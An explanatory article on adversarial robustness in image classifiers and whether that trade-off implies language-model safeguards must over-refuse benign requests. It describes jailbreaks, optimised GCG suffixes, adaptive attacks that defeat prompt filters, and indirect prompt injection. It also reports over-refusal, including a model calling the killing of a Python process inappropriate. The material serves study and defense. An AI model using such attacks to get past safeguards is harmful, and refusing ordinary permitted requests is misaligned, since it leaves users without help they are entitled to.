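# The robustness-accuracy trade-off in image classifiers as a precedent for over-refusal in language models

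## What does the vision result say, and why is it applied to refusals?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". In the early 2010s researchers found that they could make good classifiers fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. The main remedy since then has been adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on the most damaging alterations they can find. This works up to a point, but classifiers trained this way usually do worse on unaltered pictures (by about eight percentage points in one early and much-cited case). The best-known paper on this effect is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). They found that adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered pictures when there was little training data. With the full training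 set it reduced accuracy, and the reduction grew with the size of the permitted alterations. They argued that this loss may be impossible to remove with more data, more computing power or better training.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the space has 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where two labels tie for the top score.

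An adversarial example is a point just across that boundary from a picture that the classifier gets right. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as follows. Let $g_k$ be the score for label $k$, and let $x$ be a picture that the classifier correctly labels $c$. Then $z$ is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon,$$

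where $d$ measures distance and $z$ is itself a valid picture.

The perturbation set, written $\Delta$, defines which images count as close to the original. It contains all the alterations that the attacker may make. For images, these are usually the alterations that change no colour value by more than $\epsilon$, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, each in its own direction. The problem only makes sense with some limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who could move every pixel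 by more than half the range could turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a classifier labels correctly (Tsipras and colleagues call it standard accuracy). Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker alters them within the limits. The attacker may also leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

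### Training and testing against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of pictures $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, puts a maximum inside the average:

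$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each picture, the inner step of the formula finds the permitted alteration $\delta$ that makes the loss largest. The outer step adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst losses over all pictures. The unaltered picture enters the formula only as the centre of the region that the attacker searches, and has no term of its own.

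Nobody can check every alteration in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers usually search for the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. PGD starts from a random point within the limits, moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls any value that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit (the "projection"), and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a total limit of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. They then trained the network on the resulting pictures with their correct labels.

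PGD finds a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one, so a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to address this problem. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. A third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the classifier and observes its outputs. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and it remains a popular benchmark (*Reducing information dependency does not cause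 training data privacy*, 2026).

AutoAttack computes new alterations for each classifier, which makes it harder to pass than a fixed test set, where every defense faces the same hostile inputs, prepared in advance. An adaptive attack goes further because its designer knows how the particular defense works and builds the attack to defeat it. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports a test of Prompt-Guard-2-86M, a small model that screens prompts for language models, on 50 harmful prompts. Its accuracy was 61.3% when the prompts carried suffixes from GCG, a standard attack that optimises a string of text to make the language model begin a harmful answer. Under an adaptive version with the same attack budget, its accuracy fell to zero. The adaptive attack also lowered the accuracy of every other method in the comparison, including the paper's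 own.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and safeguards

Developers want language models to refuse some requests. A good model answers "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" but refuses "How do I kill a person without getting caught?", even though both questions start with the same five words.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a benign request, and its frequency is the false refusal rate. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes it as refusal behaviour that generalises beyond harmful prompts and suppresses answers to harmless ones. The trigger is often a superficial cue such as an alarming keyword (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026). Researchers measure over-refusal with collections such as XSTest, which contains safe prompts that look risky (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025). The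 Python example resembles a real case in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), in which a model trained to resist attacks described ending a Python process as inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help its safeguards were meant to withhold. The attacker keeps the intent of the question about killing a person but rephrases it or adds an optimised suffix until the model answers. Jailbreaks differ from indirect prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for an innocent user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, which affects how widely some of the claims below apply.

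Developers can train a safeguard into a language model, as adversarial training does, so that the network that writes the answers also produces the refusals. They can also add a filter, a separate program that reads the request, the reply or both and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters of this kind. Adding them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Many systems use both kinds of safeguard, and *MIXAT* (2025), which proposes a method of adversarial training, treats filters as a complement to it.

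### The inference from images to refusals

With these terms in place, the argument is short:

1. Image classifiers that withstand adversarial examples lose clean accuracy.
2. A safeguard is a classifier, because it sorts requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse.
3. So a safeguard that withstands adaptive attacks must refuse more benign requests.

Mądry and colleagues illustrate robust classification with a set of points that a straight line separates easily. They then draw a square around each point to represent the attacker's options. The line cuts through some of these squares, so the boundary has to bend around them. Similarly, a safeguard that catches every disguised version of the murder question has to cover a region around that question, and the Python question looks as if it might lie inside that region.

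But each step of the argument has a gap. Premise 1 describes what usually happens when people train robust image classifiers, but the "must" in the conclusion would be justified only if the loss of accuracy were inherent to robustness. Premise 2 is literally true of a filter with two outputs, but it fits a trained-in safeguard less exactly, because refusing is one of many things a text generator can do. And even if a robust safeguard does make more mistakes on ordinary requests, the additional mistakes could in principle all be harmful requests it lets through rather than benign ones it refuses.

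### Who draws the parallel, and how strongly

Researchers applied the methods from vision to language models before they applied the argument about the trade-off. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers both altered images and jailbreaks, and its experiments on CIFAR-10 include a setting that lowers clean performance as it raises robust performance. *MIXAT* applies the min-max formula for images to prompts, with rephrasings and suffixes among the permitted alterations. It also borrows a term from vision when it claims a better "robustness-accuracy tradeoff", although its utility scores for language models include willingness to answer safe prompts as well as exam-style accuracy.

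Akhondzadeh and colleagues compare a classifier's goal of keeping the correct label probable under the worst alteration of the image with a language model's goal of not complying with a disguised harmful request. Their formula for the language model averages over harmful requests only, so it does not penalise refusing benign ones. They add a separate term for that, but list over-refusal as a remaining drawback. They do not call it unavoidable, and they ask for measurements that would distinguish a better boundary between safe and unsafe requests from broader refusal.

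Other papers use stronger language. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) hypothesises that any attempt to minimise the remaining risk "will necessarily increase" the loss of utility or usability. This is close to the conclusion of the numbered argument, at least for filters, but it is only a hypothesis, and experiments on existing filters cannot show that the increase is necessary. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off between robustness and utility "fundamental", based on a comparison of training methods, and then claims that its own method achieves competitive robustness with "fully preserved utility". That method still refused 97.3% of a set of benign prompts designed to look harmful, so "utility" there cannot include willingness to answer such prompts.

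Two papers cite Tsipras and colleagues directly, but they make opposing arguments. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) write that robustness may "fundamentally trade off against accuracy", and they list the vision theorem next to their own in a table of impossibility results. Their theorem is that no program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can simultaneously vary smoothly with its input, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. The proof does not rely on the vision result, and the paper explicitly excludes trained-in safeguards and classifiers that reject requests, which are the safeguards that refuse people.

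Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the same vision paper but disagree with the lesson others have taken from it. They write that the idea that adversarial training always makes models worse "does not hold in practice" if developers make a concerted effort. They report that they made Gemini harder to attack without noticeable losses on other tasks. This report comes from people who train a widely used model, and it counts against simply transferring premise 1 to language models. It is limited evidence about refusals, though, because their work concerns indirect prompt injection, where the model has to ignore a planted command and carry on with the user's task, which it can do without refusing anyone. They also say that training alone cannot fully remove the vulnerability. A partial gain in robustness may do little harm to performance on other tasks even if complete robustness would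 do a lot.

Similar evidence comes from language systems that do not refuse. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score text, including those that rank search results and the reward models that grade a language model's answers during training. Moderate adversarial training made them more robust to several kinds of attack without necessarily making them less effective, and it often made them more effective. However, protection against one kind of attack did not reliably carry over to another. For example, training against word swaps helped little, and sometimes did harm, when the attacker inserted whole sentences.

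## How much clean accuracy do robust image classifiers lose?

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the main public leaderboard labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, about six percentage points below the best ordinary classifier (one trained without adversarial examples). It may be only about two points below an ordinary classifier of similar design. The loss is usually larger on datasets with more classes. Published estimates vary mainly because researchers compare robust classifiers with different baselines. For a few years, some defenses seemed to avoid the loss, but only because their designers had tested them with unsuitable attacks.

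### Early evidence

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers built for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers dated from 2012 to 2017, and their clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. For each one, the researchers searched for the smallest alterations that would make it give a chosen wrong label. Among the best classifiers, higher accuracy went with smaller alterations, roughly as follows:

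$$\text{distortion} = \big[2.9\,\ln(1-\text{acc}) + 6.2\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

Here acc is clean accuracy as a fraction, and distortion is the largest change to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with 56.9% accuracy, the formula gives a distortion of about 0.038. For NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 at 82.7%, it gives about 0.011, so an attacker could fool NASNet with changes less than a third as large.

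Su and colleagues fitted this formula to only six of the 18 classifiers, the ones that no other classifier beat on both accuracy and resistance. The other 12 do not follow it. One small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, had an accuracy of 59.1% and was still among the easiest to fool. ResNets became both more accurate and slightly harder to fool as they got deeper. More importantly, none of the 18 had been trained against attacks, and the stronger attacks fooled almost all of them nearly every time. The comparison shows how vulnerability varied among ordinary classifiers, but it does not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when a developer makes it robust.

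Tsipras and colleagues measured that more directly. They trained the same networks with and without adversarial training, using different amounts of data from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with its classes merged into broad groups such as "dog" and "bird". At the time, many researchers thought of adversarial training as a kind of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. If so, it should increase clean accuracy.

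Adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when training data were scarce, and the benefit was clearest on MNIST. The researchers also tested whether clean accuracy fell only because the network never saw unaltered images during training. It still fell when they mixed those images back in.

This result shows that the loss can appear as data become more plentiful, but even more data might still remove it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is plenty for an ordinary classifier but might be far too few for a robust one.

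### Defenses that seemed to cost nothing

Around the same time, other researchers proposed defenses that left an ordinary classifier in place and added a step in front of it, such as cleaning up the picture or resizing it at random. If these had worked, they would have provided robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy, because the classifier was unchanged.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose original papers all reported robustness against attackers with full access to the network. They tailored their attacks to each defense and stayed within the original paper's limits on alterations. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples, which an attacker could still find another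 way. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

Some of the reductions were very large:

- PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each picture before an ordinary classifier sees it. Its designers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 9%, on a classifier with 95% clean accuracy.
- A defense that randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures went from 32.8% to zero.
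- A set of other picture transformations, also for ImageNet, went from over 60% to zero.
- Thermometer encoding, which rewrites colour values in a different format, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. It fell to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

The two defenses without the flaw were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found no reason to lower the original claims. The other reached only 15%, against alterations about half as large. The only method that kept substantial robustness at the usual limit on alterations was therefore already known to reduce clean accuracy.

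The results for these nine defenses are a reason to be suspicious of any report of high robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy until someone has attacked the defense properly. Croce and Hein's later tests with AutoAttack gave further reason for suspicion. Still, nine defenses from one conference cannot show that it is impossible to make a classifier robust without losing clean accuracy.

### What VanillaBench measured

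Papers on robust classifiers usually report the new classifier's clean and robust accuracy, but they rarely report an ordinary classifier's accuracy for comparison. Readers cannot tell from a clean accuracy of 84% whether making the classifier robust lowered it by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this difference for 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with AutoAttack.

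RobustBench has four tracks. Three of them limit how far an attacker can change any single colour value, to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fourth also uses CIFAR-10, but it limits the total Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74, so the attacker in the fourth track is generally weaker.

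Bunzel compared each robust classifier with several baselines. Most came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results: the best ordinary classifier, the median one, the median of the ten best, and the best one available by the year the robust classifier appeared. Another baseline was the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. For 94 of the 184 classifiers with a match, nobody had published that figure, so Bunzel used a related architecture. The losses below are averages in percentage points.

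| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robust classifiers | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 76.36% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Loss against the best ordinary classifier | 12.01 | 7.71 | 29.47 | 17.88 |
| Loss against the best up to the same year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 29.40 | 17.76 |
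| Loss against the median of the ten best | 11.79 | 7.50 | 27.19 | 16.73 |
| Loss against the median ordinary classifier | 11.41 | 7.11 | 24.34 | 9.48 |
| Loss against the same or a related architecture | 7.59 | 3.50 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
| Loss against exactly the same architecture | 7.92 | 4.04 | 13.96 | 8.52 |

Robust classifiers lose an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary classifier, depending on the track. The average loss is 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with a matched architecture, or 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact matches are counted.

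The first of these ranges is useful to a company choosing between the best robust classifier and the best ordinary one. It is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, because the classifiers also differ in architecture and often in training data. When Bunzel left out ordinary classifiers that used additional training data, the best accuracy stayed the same on every track and the loss against the median fell by a point at most. Bunzel warns, however, that the website's labels for additional data are not fully reliable. Matching classifiers by year also made little difference, because ordinary classifiers had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

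The comparisons by architecture come closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but they also have problems. The figure of 17.47 for CIFAR-100 looks too high. The most robust classifier on that track, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure used for this architecture on CIFAR-10. It is not plausible for CIFAR-100, where a closely related network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75%. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use the CIFAR-10 figure by mistake. Against 80.75%, the loss would be 5.62 points. The average over exact matches, 13.96, avoids this problem but covers only ten classifiers.

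Other choices probably make the loss look too small. Bunzel substitutes WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16, but it is shallower and narrower and may well be less accurate than an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would be. For ImageNet, Bunzel used each architecture's accuracy under its original training recipe and left out later, improved recipes. Robust classifiers from 2023 or 2024 could use several years of better training methods. Bunzel suggests training ordinary versions of the same networks under one protocol, which would solve most of these problems.

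### One classifier, several answers

The leading entry on the main CIFAR-10 track, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. How much clean accuracy it loses depends a lot on which baseline it is compared with.

The robust WideResNet-94-16 has 93.60% clean accuracy, which is 5.90 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data (99.50%) and 5.30 points below the median one (98.90%). An exact comparison would require the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-94-16, which nobody has published. The loss is 1.74 points against an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, a slightly smaller model for which Bunzel uses 95.34%, and 2.4 points against an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (96.0%).

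On 10,000 unaltered pictures, the robust classifier makes about 640 mistakes and the best ordinary classifier makes 50. The stand-in makes 466, so the robust classifier makes 37% more mistakes than the stand-in. A developer could accurately describe the robust classifier as having almost 13 times the error rate of the best alternative or as being less than two percentage points less accurate than a similar network. The second comparison is more relevant to whether robustness itself reduces accuracy, although the 1.74-point difference is probably an underestimate because the stand-in is a much smaller network.

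### Robust classifiers that beat their baselines

In a few matched comparisons, the robust classifier has higher clean accuracy. Bunzel counts two, one ahead by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 track with the distance limit and the other by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Bunzel also mentions a third, the most robust classifier on the same CIFAR-10 track, which has 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points more than its stand-in.

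A single robust classifier with no loss of accuracy would show that the loss is not universal, but the margins in these cases are small compared with the uncertainty in the baselines. Both CIFAR-10 cases rely on stand-in baselines. When Bunzel counted only exact matches on that track, every robust classifier was at least 0.84 points behind. The ImageNet baseline has the same architecture as the robust classifier, but it was trained with the older recipe. An ordinary network trained with a modern recipe might easily make up 0.39 points.

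No robust classifier on the main CIFAR-10 track had higher clean accuracy than its matched baseline. The closest was 0.11 points behind, or 2.18 points counting only exact matches. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest loss on that track relative to the best ordinary classifier, at 4.27 points.

### The trend since 2018

The loss has shrunk over time, most clearly on ImageNet. Robust classifiers published in 2020 averaged 60.25% clean accuracy there, about 30 points below the best ordinary classifier of the time. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, and the gap had fallen to less than 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the average gap fell from about 15 points in 2020 to just over 6 in 2023, then rose to about 8 in 2024.

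The 2018 figures understate the CIFAR-10 difference at 6.4 points, which makes it look as if there has been almost no progress since. They rely on an incomplete list from Papers with Code, which gives 93.57% as the best ordinary accuracy up to 2018. But WideResNet, a 2016 design, reaches 96.0% in Bunzel's own table of architectures.

The newer classifiers are also much more robust. Adversarial training gave 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues tested it in 2018. By 2023 the record under AutoAttack was 71.07%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with a classifier that had 93.68% clean accuracy. The MeanSparse network then reached 75.28% with almost the same clean accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy have both improved a lot since 2018, which would not have happened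 if researchers had only been choosing different points on a fixed trade-off.

Much of this progress came from larger networks and far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 500 million samples, most of them images made by generative models. They also found that earlier researchers had used their computing power inefficiently. One of their smaller networks, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% robust accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was about one point higher than that of the earlier record holder by Wang and colleagues (2023), a network more than three times its size.

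Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their experiments that, as classifiers are scaled up, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The forecast does not cover such a classifier's clean accuracy.

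The newest RobustBench entry in Bunzel's data is from 2024, so VanillaBench cannot show whether the loss has continued to shrink. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) measured the accuracy of networks pretrained on ImageNet before and after adversarial training, so it needs no stand-ins. For ViT-B, a network with 85 million parameters, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.26% to 85.04%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 41.16%. Two other networks lost 11 and 15 points of clean accuracy on the same dataset.

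The loss was about twice as large on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B's clean accuracy fell from 86.10% to 64.14%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 80.94% to 58.82%, and the network gained only 14.92% robust accuracy.

These networks are far from the record, and Wang and colleagues trained them on a single consumer graphics card, so the results give little evidence about the smallest loss achievable in 2026. They do show that a developer with a modern network and ordinary resources should still expect a large loss. The paper's own method, which updates only about 5% of the parameters, did not reduce this loss. On CIFAR-10, it gave ViT-B slightly higher robustness (41.61%) but lower clean accuracy (82.55%) than full adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues say that the trade-off "is not eliminated".

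The training objective mattered more. Wang and colleagues trained all of ViT-B with MART, a version of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.16% to 44.73%, while clean accuracy fell by another nine points, to 75.91%.

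## Why might some accuracy loss be unavoidable?

Researchers have constructed classification problems in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, however much data it is trained on. In the best-known example, most of the useful evidence is so weak that a small change to the input reverses it. Experiments show that photographs also contain fragile evidence and that ordinary classifiers use it. An unavoidable loss of accuracy is therefore plausible for photographs, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to show that photographs contain too little robust evidence to compensate for the fragile evidence that a robust classifier doesn't use.

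### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first feature agrees with the label with probability $p$. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\eta$ when the label is +1 and on $-\eta$ when it is −1. The attacker may change each feature by up to $\epsilon$.

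Suppose that $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. A classifier that looks only at $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The attacker cannot lower this accuracy, because a change of 0.2 can turn a 1 into 0.8 but cannot make it negative.

The sign of each weak feature matches the label only about 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 features is much more informative. For an input labelled +1, the average has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. Zero is therefore three standard deviations below the mean, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

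Now the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature of that input. The mean of the average falls from 0.1 to −0.1, three standard deviations below zero, so the classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.2 is small compared with the natural variation in any single feature, but it has a large effect on the average because the attacker shifts all 900 features in the same direction, whereas natural variation mostly cancels out.

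Combining both kinds of evidence does not help much. The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy uses all 901 features, and it is almost as fragile as the average:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best combination for clean accuracy | 99.95% | 0.6% |

### The theorem

A cleverer classifier might seem able to get most of the benefit of the weak features without the vulnerability. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker's limit $\epsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, then

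$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

The proof needs only one attack. The attacker leaves $x_1$ alone and subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature, so that the weak features look exactly as they would if the input had the opposite label. Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is right, and $v$ its error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is wrong. Its overall clean error is then

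$$pu + (1-p)v \leq \delta.$$

Consider an input labelled +1 with $x_1 = +1$. After the attack, its weak features look like those of an input labelled −1. The whole input is now indistinguishable from a clean input that is labelled −1 and has a misleading $x_1$. The classifier gives the correct answer, +1, only if it would have made a mistake on that clean input. Averaged over the two labels, this happens at rate $v$. By the same reasoning, when $x_1$ was wrong to begin with, the classifier survives the attack at rate $u$. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $pv + (1-p)u$, and because $p$ is at least one half,

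$$pv + (1-p)u \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)v + pu\big] \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any one permitted attack, which completes the proof.

The feature $x_1$ is right for 95% of inputs, so to reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier has to overrule it in at least four out of five cases where it is wrong. But the attacker can make any input where $x_1$ is right look just like one of those cases, and the classifier will then wrongly overrule $x_1$.

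### Why more data does not help

The proof covers every possible rule for turning inputs into labels, regardless of how the classifier was trained. This includes a rule chosen by someone who knows the distribution exactly. More data would bring an ordinary classifier closer to the combination in the table that is most accurate on clean inputs and has almost no robustness.

A shortage of data is a separate possible cause. Tsipras and colleagues contrast their result with 2018 work by Schmidt and others, who studied a problem where robust classifiers need many more examples than ordinary ones but can be both accurate and robust with enough data. A loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could come from either cause or both.

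Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in the constructed problem, ordinary training gives a standard type of linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the same classifier ignore the weak features completely, so its accuracy is $p$ with or without an attack. No classifier for this problem has higher robust accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy does not come from a flaw in adversarial training here either.

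### The assumptions behind the result

The theorem relies on several features of the construction, including that $x_1$ is sometimes wrong. If $p$ were 1, a classifier could use $x_1$ alone and never make a mistake.

The trade-off also requires an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. If the attacker's limit were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the average would still be right about 99.2% of the time under attack, and there would be little reason to stop using it.

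A third assumption is that the correct label stays the same after the attack, even though 900 of the 901 features now point to the other label. This is reasonable for photographs, because a person would not notice the change, but in the constructed problem it is true only by definition.

The theorem's most important assumption is that there is only one strong feature. Suppose there were three, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others given the label. A majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time, and the attacker could not change the result, so the conflict between robustness and accuracy would almost disappear. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed that no classifier for their problem could be both robust and very accurate. How far the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on whether robust evidence in photographs is similarly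 scarce.

### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real pictures contain anything like the weak features. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

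$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if the correlation remains positive after the worst permitted alteration of each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attack can remove or reverse that correlation. In the 901-feature example, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and an attack can reduce it only to 0.7. Each weak feature has a correlation of about 0.1, which an attack can change to about −0.1.

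Nobody can list the features that a neural network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues isolated the fragile ones indirectly. They built a new training set as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target label at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Put the altered picture in the new training set with the label "cat".

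To a person, the resulting pictures look ordinary but wrongly labeled. Only what the alteration added should systematically connect a picture to its new label. The researchers trained new networks on these pictures in the usual way, then tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

They also made a second version in which the target depended on the original class, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "frog". This is a harder test because a network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and get every test picture wrong.

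| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy, so the networks had learned something from the tiny alterations that also helped them recognise unaltered pictures. This is strong evidence that the alterations contain information about the classes, and that an ordinary network can learn it even when the visible content suggests a different class.

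In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. An ordinary network trained on these pictures had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy, although its training included no adversarial examples. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the resulting classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

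### What critics replied

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations in the random version might also add faint traces of robust features, and found that a network could get a little test accuracy from these traces. The second version mostly avoids this problem, because robust features there favour the wrong label. Goh also noted that the formal definition of "useful and non-robust" is too broad, because it can include a combination of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that such features could not have produced the test accuracy they measured.

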